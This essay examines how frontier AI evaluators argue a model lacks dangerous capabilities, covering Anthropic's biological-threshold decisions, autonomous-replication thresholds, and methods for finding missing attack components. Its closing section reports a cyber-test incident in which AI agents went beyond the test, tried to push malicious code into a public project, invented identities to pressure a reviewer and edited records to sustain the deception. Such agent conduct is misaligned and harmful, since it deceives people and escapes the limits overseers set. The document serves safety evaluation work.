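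Margins also need to be large enough to cover poor elicitation. Better scaffolding alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one type of software flaw fourteenfold. Developers now elicit performance more thoroughly, so the typical gap between measured and actual ability may be smaller, but they can't measure how much undiscovered techniques would raise scores.

The disagreement depends on how likely a model is to find, or enable, a serious pathway that avoids all the known bottlenecks. The margin argument is persuasive for a weak model and an amateur attacker, but Barnett and Thiergart's objection is much stronger for a highly capable model acting alone, because experience with human attackers is a poor guide to what the model might try.

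### The 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. Anthropic's policy at the time required them if a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold. In effect, Anthropic had to make a convincing inability argument or apply the safeguards.

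The Anthropic system card for the model distinguishes *rule-out* tests, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, from *rule-in* tests, which are meant to show that it has crossed it. Most were rule-out tests. The biological results were mixed.

| Test | Level that Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score: acceptable; 5 times or more: significant extra risk | 2.53 times |
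| Two long virology tasks | Below 0.50: ruled out; above 0.80: ruled in | 0.83 and 0.72, with five attempts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the experts |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | Better on 17 of 33 |
| DNA design and order screening | A complete design that evades several screening methods | Passed parts, never the whole |
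| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25 per cent, and the group that also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Every participant's plan had critical failures. The ratio between the averages, 2.53, was within the level that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company decided it was too close to rule out the risk. That decision was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent, the ratio would have been 2.8, and a change of that size is well within the 13-point margin that Anthropic reported around each average.

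Anthropic could not rely on the model's failures to declare it safe, because it could not show that the failed components were necessary to cause harm. A strict inability argument might still have supported that conclusion, since every plan had critical failures and no DNA design passed the whole test. But real attackers could spend months correcting a plan, and they might get help with DNA design from another tool or person. Anthropic also considered written plans a weak stand-in for real attempts and was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, which Ho and Berg also identified as an open question.

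Anthropic did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold either. It called the safeguards precautionary and reserved the right to remove them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. The evidence couldn't settle whether the model had crossed it, but it was enough to justify the safeguards because omitting necessary ones would be much worse than applying unnecessary ones. Suppose that an unnecessary safeguard does one unit of harm, and that omitting a necessary one does 1,000. If the safeguard works, it is worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 1,000. A few inconclusive tests can't establish that the chance is lower than that.

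In the same system card, Anthropic was much more confident that the model fell below the next level, ASL-4, which concerned substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes. It ruled this level out partly because the model did poorly on most of a set of computational biology tasks and because a specialist who tested it for two days saw little improvement over an earlier model. However, the company described its ASL-4 threat models as preliminary and subject to change. The model may well have been far below this threshold, but its failures on tests drawn from a preliminary list do not rule out pathways missing from that list.

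### System cards after models pass most of the tests

By 2026, Anthropic could no longer use many of these tests to argue that a model lacked a capability. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview in April, notes that the model had saturated many concrete tests. Anthropic therefore put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk.

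The September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark on both. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, more than twice the experts' average of 0.22. It did worse on DNA design and order screening, where it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic plans to retire that test because it can pass designs that would not work and fail designs that might, so the model's poor result is weak evidence that it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure.

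For known weapons, Anthropic has therefore stopped relying on an inability argument. It treats the model as having reached CB-1 and argues that classifiers, access controls and protection against theft keep the risk low. Goemans and colleagues would call this a *control* argument, which can succeed even if the model has the dangerous capability. It can still fail if the task list omits a pathway that the safeguards also do not cover.

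For the CB-2 threshold, which covers new weapons, Anthropic still argues that the model isn't capable enough, but the evidence comes mainly from experts who work with the model. They found that it rarely produced original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, overstated what its designs could achieve and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would notice. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, and no expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Ratings that differ this much among three people can't show precisely where the model stands relative to the threshold.

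These weaknesses support the conclusion only if a team cannot compensate for them. Anthropic's testers observed that users who knew how to challenge the model often caught its errors, while others repeated them. CB-2 assumes a well-resourced team, which could include such users. The weaknesses block the pathway if catching the errors requires the same rare specialists that the model is supposed to replace, but they may not if a good biologist from another field can catch them.

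In a harmless exercise described in the same system card, five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them apart from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed. The exercise suggests that people without the relevant speciality can make up for some of the model's weaknesses, but with only five teams and no laboratory work, it can't show that a similar team could develop a weapon.

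Anthropic's confidence has also declined. In June, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 called the finding that the model was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic maintained the inability argument but restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities in case the argument was wrong, and it kept those restrictions for Mythos 5.1.

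Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 places the model below the threshold for automated AI research because it was not close to replacing the company's researchers and because AI had not dramatically accelerated progress. The September card for Mythos 5.1 gives the same reasons and defines dramatic acceleration as a sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic reported that METR's external testing of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with this assessment. Both reasons concern research as a whole, so they depend less on a list of components than the biological tests do.

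### Can a threshold avoid the list?

CB-2 describes a role that a model could fill but does not list the skills the model would need. If a qualitative threshold like this were enough by itself, evaluators could avoid the problem of incomplete lists. In 2023, a member of the team behind the twelve replication tasks tried this approach by drafting a threshold for autonomous replication as a whole.

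In the draft, an agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffolding, and some money. It crosses the threshold if it can fund and create copies of itself, adapt to the kinds of changes that might happen within a year, and become plausibly difficult to shut down. The draft removes several obstacles to make this testable. For example, the agent needs to make only a few copies, and evaluators assume favourable conditions wherever a realistic test would be unsafe. These simplifications suit an inability argument because an agent that fails the easier task would probably fail the real one.

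Judging an agent against the whole definition would still be expensive and require many judgement calls, so another team might reach a different verdict. The draft therefore returns to lists of tasks. One contains tasks that almost any agent capable of replication should manage, such as opening an email account or fixing a bug in its own browsing tool. Another contains harder tasks, such as building a website for a freelance client for about 2,000 dollars. A developer could commit to ensuring that its models can complete fewer than, say, half of the harder tasks.

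That commitment has the same problem as aggregate scores. The draft acknowledges that an agent might replicate without some of the harder skills, so a model that passes 40 per cent of the tasks could still have everything it needs for one pathway. The definition also assumes a certain kind of pathway, because it requires the agent to earn more money than it spends, which a model spreading across household devices might not need to do.

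Still, thinking about the whole capability helped fill a gap in the twelve earlier tasks. The draft's harder list includes a task on infecting other people's computers, because an agent could use this skill to get computing power without paying for it.

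## How missing components can be found

People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out, so evaluators need to do more than ask experts whether a task list is complete. They need methods that make them search for missing items, that estimate how many remain, or that detect the effects of those they haven't found.

### Why reading the list is not enough

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. One group of college students saw a tree with six branches and a category called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of those six branches removed. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. Their instructions warned that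 the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

| Category | Full tree (93 students) | Three branches removed (29 students) | Other three removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
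| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems", going by the full tree | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw a shortened tree assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could see, when all of those failures belonged under "all other problems". In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely. A reviewer who reads an incomplete list of routes to a harm may likewise overlook the gap and think the harm less likely.

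Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those with a shortened tree put 21.5 failures under "all other problems", when the correct figure was 44.1. The researchers considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their data are slightly more favourable to the mechanics, who moved about 41 per cent of the missing failures into the right category, compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took part.

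Later studies found the same effect, known as pruning bias. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible causes, including how easily people can think of the missing items and how far they trust the tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not fully correct for the omissions. It also found that people asked for many causes of failure gave a lower share to "all other problems" than people asked for only a few. The longer task felt harder, and people with little knowledge apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. Asking a non-specialist to name ten omissions could therefore make a list seem more complete than it is.

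Participants in these experiments estimated percentages, so the results don't show how well people can name missing branches when asked directly. The results are still a good reason not to treat an expert's approval of a list as strong evidence that the list is complete.

### Three ways to search for missing items

Engineers have developed several methods that make people search for omissions in a fixed order. An example can illustrate three of them. Suppose parents keep biscuits in a jar on a high shelf and want to know whether their four-year-old can get one. They list two components, reaching the jar and opening it. The child can't reach the shelf, so they conclude that the child can't get a biscuit.

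To draw an attack tree, an analyst starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. At each point, the analyst asks whether there are several ways to achieve the goal, any of which would be enough, or several requirements, all of which the attacker must meet. The analyst then splits each answer in the same way until every item is specific enough to test. The parents' tree might begin like this:

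- Eat a biscuit (any one of these is enough)
  - Take one from the jar (all of these are necessary)
    - Get the jar within reach
    - Open it
    - Finish before a parent comes back
  - Persuade someone to hand one over
  - Find biscuits somewhere else

Comparing the tree with the parents' list shows that the list lacks one component (finishing in time) and two pathways. Splitting "get the jar within reach" would reveal more omissions, such as climbing on a chair.

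*MATRA* (2026) builds attack trees for applications that use AI agents. The analyst splits each harmful outcome into objectives, picks relevant techniques from public collections of known threats, and works out where in the application an attacker could use each one. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses similar trees for a healthcare system and separates the attack itself from its preconditions, which must hold before the attack can begin. This distinction is useful for checking capability tests because evaluators often supply the preconditions, as they did in the 2023 replication tasks by giving the agents working accounts.

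*HAZOP*, short for hazard and operability study, is a method from the chemical industry. A team divides a process into parts and writes down what each part is supposed to do. It then applies a fixed set of *guide words*, such as "no", "more", "part of" and "late", to each part. Each combination describes a way the process could depart from the plan, and the team records its possible causes and consequences. To search a task list, evaluators can ask what would happen if the attacker's step departed from the plan in that way. The parents could apply this to "get the jar within reach":

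| Guide word | Departure from the plan | Possible addition to the list |
|---|---|---|
| No | The child never gets the jar down | Taking a packet from the shopping bag |
| Part of | The child can touch the jar but not lift it | Knocking it down with a broom |
| Other than | Someone else gets the jar down | Persuading an older sister |
| Late | The child gets the jar after the parents have gone to bed | Waiting for a better moment |

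*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a version for people who decide whether an AI system is safe enough. They would have 90 minutes, without automated help, to go through the system with the words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". They would look for unrecorded reasons to doubt the safety argument.

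HAZOP can be weak at analysing rare, severe events. *Duck, Duck, Black Swan* (Sharpe, 2024) warns that chemical hazard analysts tend to simplify such events. The method also needs a written step to start from. *ARGOS* (2026) criticises automated hazard analyses for robots because they begin with a fixed list of functions, such as moving and lifting, although users can ask the robot for almost anything. Evaluators face the same problem with an AI agent that chooses its own actions.

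*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or *STPA*, looks at how people and machines control each other. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) divides it into four stages, which the parents could follow like this:

1. Identify the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a spoiled dinner, and the hazard is a child who eats more than one biscuit beforehand.
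2. Draw the control structure. Each parent can give or refuse permission, and learns what the child has eaten by looking in the jar.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. It could be missing when needed, present when it should not be, badly timed, or too long or too short. For example, a parent might give permission after the other parent has already done so.
4. Work out how this could happen. The parents might not have spoken to each other, and one missing biscuit might not be noticeable in a full jar.

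In this scenario, each parent follows the one-biscuit rule and the child asks politely, but the child gets two biscuits. A test of the child's skills would not reveal the problem, which comes from the interaction between people who are each doing what they intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes this point about AI systems, where a loss can occur even when every part of a control loop works properly. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that such interactions are becoming a more common and important cause of accidents.

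The table compares the three methods.

| Method | What it can find | Main cost | What it would miss | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | Missing components and pathways | Each new branch needs further splitting | Routes unknown to the people drawing the tree | Irregular organises its scenario tests around attack trees; other researchers use them to assess the security of AI applications |
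| HAZOP | Missing components and ways around a listed step | Ten steps and seven guide words make 70 questions for a team | Routes that have nothing in common with the listed steps | A proposal for safety decisions |
| STPA | Interactions, including some where nothing has failed | The team must map the people and software around the model | Anything outside the control structure the team has drawn | Researchers have applied it to frontier AI, mainly to find hazards and safeguards |

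In work on AI, STPA has mostly produced rules for keeping a system safe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for example, turns a hazard into the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities. Evaluators could also use STPA to find gaps in a task suite, by checking whether each unsafe situation it identifies would arise in at least one task.

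Language models can reduce the work these searches take. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses a language model to carry out STPA with an engineer. Its instructions require the model to state that it may have missed hazards in particular areas, and to ask the engineer for additions after each major stage. This is better than presenting a finished list for approval, though the engineer still has to think of what is missing.

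### What nuclear engineers do about omissions

No search can show that nothing is missing. Nuclear engineers call the resulting doubt *completeness uncertainty*. They distinguish it from uncertainty about the numbers in a risk assessment and about how to model the events the assessment includes.

A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows what an analysis can overlook. The plant had five emergency cooling systems that were designed to be independent. But their control cables ran close together, and Slovic and colleagues report that the fire damaged all five systems. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk of all five failing together.

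Engineers treat completeness uncertainty differently depending on whether they know what their analysis leaves out. If they know, they can make a pessimistic assumption about the missing part and calculate how much it could matter, and they can restrict how others use the results. For example, a study of a reactor at full power can't support a decision about maintenance during shutdown. If engineers don't know what is missing, they can't calculate its effect, so they rely on safety margins and several layers of protection. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) recommends similar strategies for systems built on language models, such as making a system stronger than seems necessary and dividing it up so that damage can't spread.

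Pessimistic assumptions work well for a missing component. If evaluators know that they have no test for obtaining materials, they can assume that the attacker always obtains them and still rely on the model's failure at another necessary step. But if they assume that a whole untested pathway always works, their estimate of the chance of harm becomes 100 per cent. They then have to test the pathway, find evidence that it is difficult or rely on safeguards.

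Even mature fields have trouble listing every way a system can fail. The Maeslant barrier, which protects part of the Dutch coast from storm surges, has a formal reliability analysis that estimates how likely it is to stay open in a storm. People had raised concerns that the analysis left out relevant failures, so Waasdorp (2025), in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, investigated whether a selected set of these could be identified and added to the estimate. A storm surge barrier has a fixed design and one main job, so its possible failures should be much easier to list than the ways to misuse a general AI model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the numbers in them. Existing analyses usually handle this disagreement by describing several scenarios rather than assigning probabilities.

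### Estimating how many items two teams missed

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how many components are missing without knowing what they are. The method, called *capture–recapture*, comes from counting animals. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If half of the new batch have marks, the ecologists probably caught about half of the lake's fish the first time.

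Suppose that two teams work separately to list the components of an attack. Team A lists 20 and Team B lists 15, with 10 in common. Team B has found half of Team A's components. If it has also found half of all the components that exist, its 15 are half of the total. In general, if the teams list n₁ and n₂ components and have m in common, the estimated total is:

n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have listed 25 different components between them, and the estimate suggests that about 5 more are missing from both lists. This number depends heavily on which items count as the same. Someone has to decide, for example, whether "avoid detection" on one list matches "delete the logs" on the other. With 12 matches instead of 10, the estimate falls to 2, and with 8 it rises to about 10.

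The calculation assumes that the teams find components independently and that no component is much easier to spot than another. Teams with the same training can break these assumptions. Suppose that an attack has 40 components. Twenty are familiar to security experts, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of listing each one. The other twenty come from unfamiliar fields, and each team has only a 10 per cent chance of listing each one. On average, each team will list 20 components, and the two lists will have 16.4 in common. The estimated total is then 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24. The teams would conclude that they had missed roughly one component, when they had missed about 16.

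The size of this error depends on how closely the teams' blind spots match. If N is the true total, a and b are the average chances that each team lists a component, and c is the covariance between those chances across components, the estimate is approximately:

N / (1 + c / ab)

In this example, a and b are both 0.5 and c is 0.16, so the estimate is 40 / 1.64, or about 24. The covariance is positive when both teams tend to notice the same components, which makes the estimate too low and may falsely reassure a developer. It is negative when each team concentrates on what the other ignores, which makes the estimate too high and may waste effort. For example, a security team and a team of electrical engineers might have very few components in common on their lists because each lists only its own part of an attack on a power grid.

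The main expense of this method is the second team, which must not see the first team's list. A language model could provide another list for very little money, but two models trained on much the same text would probably miss many of the same components. The calculation also can't detect components that neither team had any chance of finding. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults several reviewers of a program all missed. Its use for dangerous-capability components is still only a proposal, as no AI developer appears to have published such an estimate.

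A search that finds every known case may still miss many others. In a related check on AI agents, Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for incidents in which its models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests. It already knew of four. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents and no others that were similar or worse. But finding four out of four is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a search that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents. All four also occurred in tests built by the same partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident.

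Evaluators can also test how well reviewers notice missing components. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes planting two or three substantive errors in a plausible analysis and asking the decision-maker to find them, without revealing how many there are. Evaluators could adapt this by deleting three components from a copy of their list before giving it to reviewers. If the reviewers notice only one of the three, they have probably overlooked many of the real gaps too. This check takes little effort, but it is informative only if the deleted components are about as hard to notice as the ones missing from the original list.

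### Comparing predicted and observed success

An end-to-end test can reveal the effect of a missing component that nobody has thought of. In the data theft example, eight independent steps with success rates of 0.9 gave a predicted success rate of 0.43 for the whole theft. Suppose that evaluators then run the whole theft in a simulation and the model succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. The ratio between the two is:

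observed / predicted = 0.05 / 0.43 ≈ 0.12

Something that the component tests didn't measure has reduced the model's success to about an eighth of the prediction. Several explanations would fit:

- The list lacks one step, at which the model succeeds 12 per cent of the time.
- It lacks two steps, and the model succeeds at each 34 per cent of the time.
- An interaction lowers the success rate at each of the eight steps from 0.9 to 0.69.

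However, the gap is too large to be explained only by failures falling in different attempts. If the list were complete and the model succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time during the theft, its overall success rate would be at least 0.2 by the Fréchet bounds.

That reasoning requires enough runs. If the 5 per cent comes from one success in 20 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, so the true rate could be above 20 per cent. With five successes in 100 attempts, the interval is about 1.6 to 11 per cent, which rules out a rate that high.

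A model can also do better than predicted if it finds a route outside the list, as agents did in the 2024 study of milestone tasks by Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues. That study made this comparison, but on harmless tasks.

A match between the predicted and measured success rates does not prove that the list is complete, because the effects of different gaps can cancel out. Suppose that steps missing from the list reduce the model's success on the listed pathway to 5 per cent, but an unlisted route works 40 per cent of the time. If the routes are independent and the model tries both, its chance of success is 1 − 0.95 × 0.6, or 43 per cent. This is what the evaluators predicted, even though their list lacks both a component and a pathway. They could discover these gaps by reading the transcripts to see which route the model took.

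The method requires a simulation of the whole pathway, which is expensive in cybersecurity and often impossible to build safely in biology. It also can't reveal components that both the list and the simulation leave out. If neither includes a security team that responds to alarms, the predicted and observed success rates may match exactly even though real attacks fail much more often.

A comparison is more convincing if evaluators record their prediction first, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers write down a prediction and a confidence level before they see each result from the people who try to break the system. In the Active Site laboratory trial, far fewer novices finished than the planners had expected, which shows how informative such a record can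 be. But the planners did not make their forecast by multiplying separate success rates, so we can't tell from the shortfall which steps were missing.

### Supplying one step at a time

Once evaluators know that something is missing, they can look for it by doing parts of the pathway for the model. A person or a tool completes one step, and the model does the rest. If the steps are independent, supplying a step that the model would complete with probability s multiplies its overall success rate by 1/s. In the data theft example, this would give:

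| What the evaluators supply | Expected success rate for the theft |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| One listed step, at which the model succeeds 90% of the time | 0.056 |
| The missing step, if there is only one | 0.43 |
| One of the two missing steps, if there are two | 0.15 |
| Both of the missing steps, if there are two | 0.43 |

Supplying a step that the model already does well has almost no effect on its success rate, but supplying a bottleneck step raises it substantially. Evaluators would need roughly 25,000 runs with the step supplied and as many without it to reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.05 from one of 0.056, but only a few dozen of each to distinguish 0.05 from 0.43. The method is therefore good at finding serious bottlenecks but poor at finding small weaknesses.

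When evaluators don't know which step is missing from their list, they can supply a whole stretch of the pathway. Suppose that the pathway has eight listed steps and the model gets from the start to the midpoint in 64 per cent of attempts, close to the 66 per cent predicted from its scores on the first four steps. When evaluators start it at the midpoint, with everything it should have by then, it finishes only 8 per cent of the time. The missing component is probably in the second half. Evaluators can then divide that half, and three divisions in all will narrow the search to the stretch around one listed step. Transcripts from that stretch should show what the model was trying to do when it failed, such as persuading an employee to approve a login.

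A starting point prepared by an expert may be tidier than one the model would reach on its own. To check for this, evaluators can also start the model from the midpoint of one of its own earlier runs. If the model finishes the task from the expert's starting point but not from its own, the cause is more likely to be an interaction, such as a forgotten password, than a missing skill.

Researchers have already used a form of this method on AI agents by supplying hints in the AGENTCYBERRANGE benchmark. Each supplied step takes expert time and requires another set of runs. The results can also be misleading if a helper gives away more than intended, because a hint about one step may help with the next.

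### Learning from incidents

Records of what people and AI agents have done can suggest items that analysts and simulations would miss. The Google DeepMind team used records of past attacks to draw up its task list. Unplanned behaviour by AI agents is a newer source, and the UK institute's August 2026 report on one of its own cyber tests documents such behaviour in unusual detail.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test covered seven models and two simulated networks, with 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took actions outside the test that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, during which it invented identities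 to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

This incident suggests several additions to a list of cyber skills. These include deceiving people who control access to something the agent needs, and keeping up a false identity when someone challenges it, as the agent tried to do by editing its earlier activity. Separate runs also interacted, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Testing each run by itself would have missed this.

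It also suggests a missing pathway. Many threat models begin with a person who wants to cause harm, but here the agents were given an ordinary test and went beyond it. OpenAI's plans for GPT-6 Astra require safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

Evaluators can turn an incident into a test fairly quickly. Two months after one incident, AISI published results from simulations of unsanctioned attacks on software projects, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is the clearest case of an incident leading to a new kind of dangerous-behaviour test. Other evaluators can learn from such incidents through public records, such as the entry listed on the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page.

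An incident shows that something is possible but not how often it will happen. The behaviour occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but the conditions were unusual. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere and doesn't know when the agents understood that their actions were real.

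Finding incidents also requires monitoring, and AISI noticed this one only because its general security systems flagged unusual data leaving the network. Monitoring can also catch behaviour that short tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only during monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review. It argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release with continuous monitoring. Developers would find more missing items this way, but they would find some only after the model had started to act on real systems.

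A test based on an incident can also become less informative if developers train models to avoid the behaviour involved, because a model may then pass without having become safer in other situations. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how one of its tests related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident, and to warn that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings.

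After an incident, people can also focus too much on what just went wrong. Slovic and colleagues cite research on flood-plain managers, who tended to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. An evaluator who adds tasks only after incidents could make the same mistake and end up with many tests of attacks on software projects but none of a route that no agent has yet tried. Waiting for a successful case is too dangerous for the most severe harms, so records of failed attempts, like the code that the reviewer refused, are especially useful to search.
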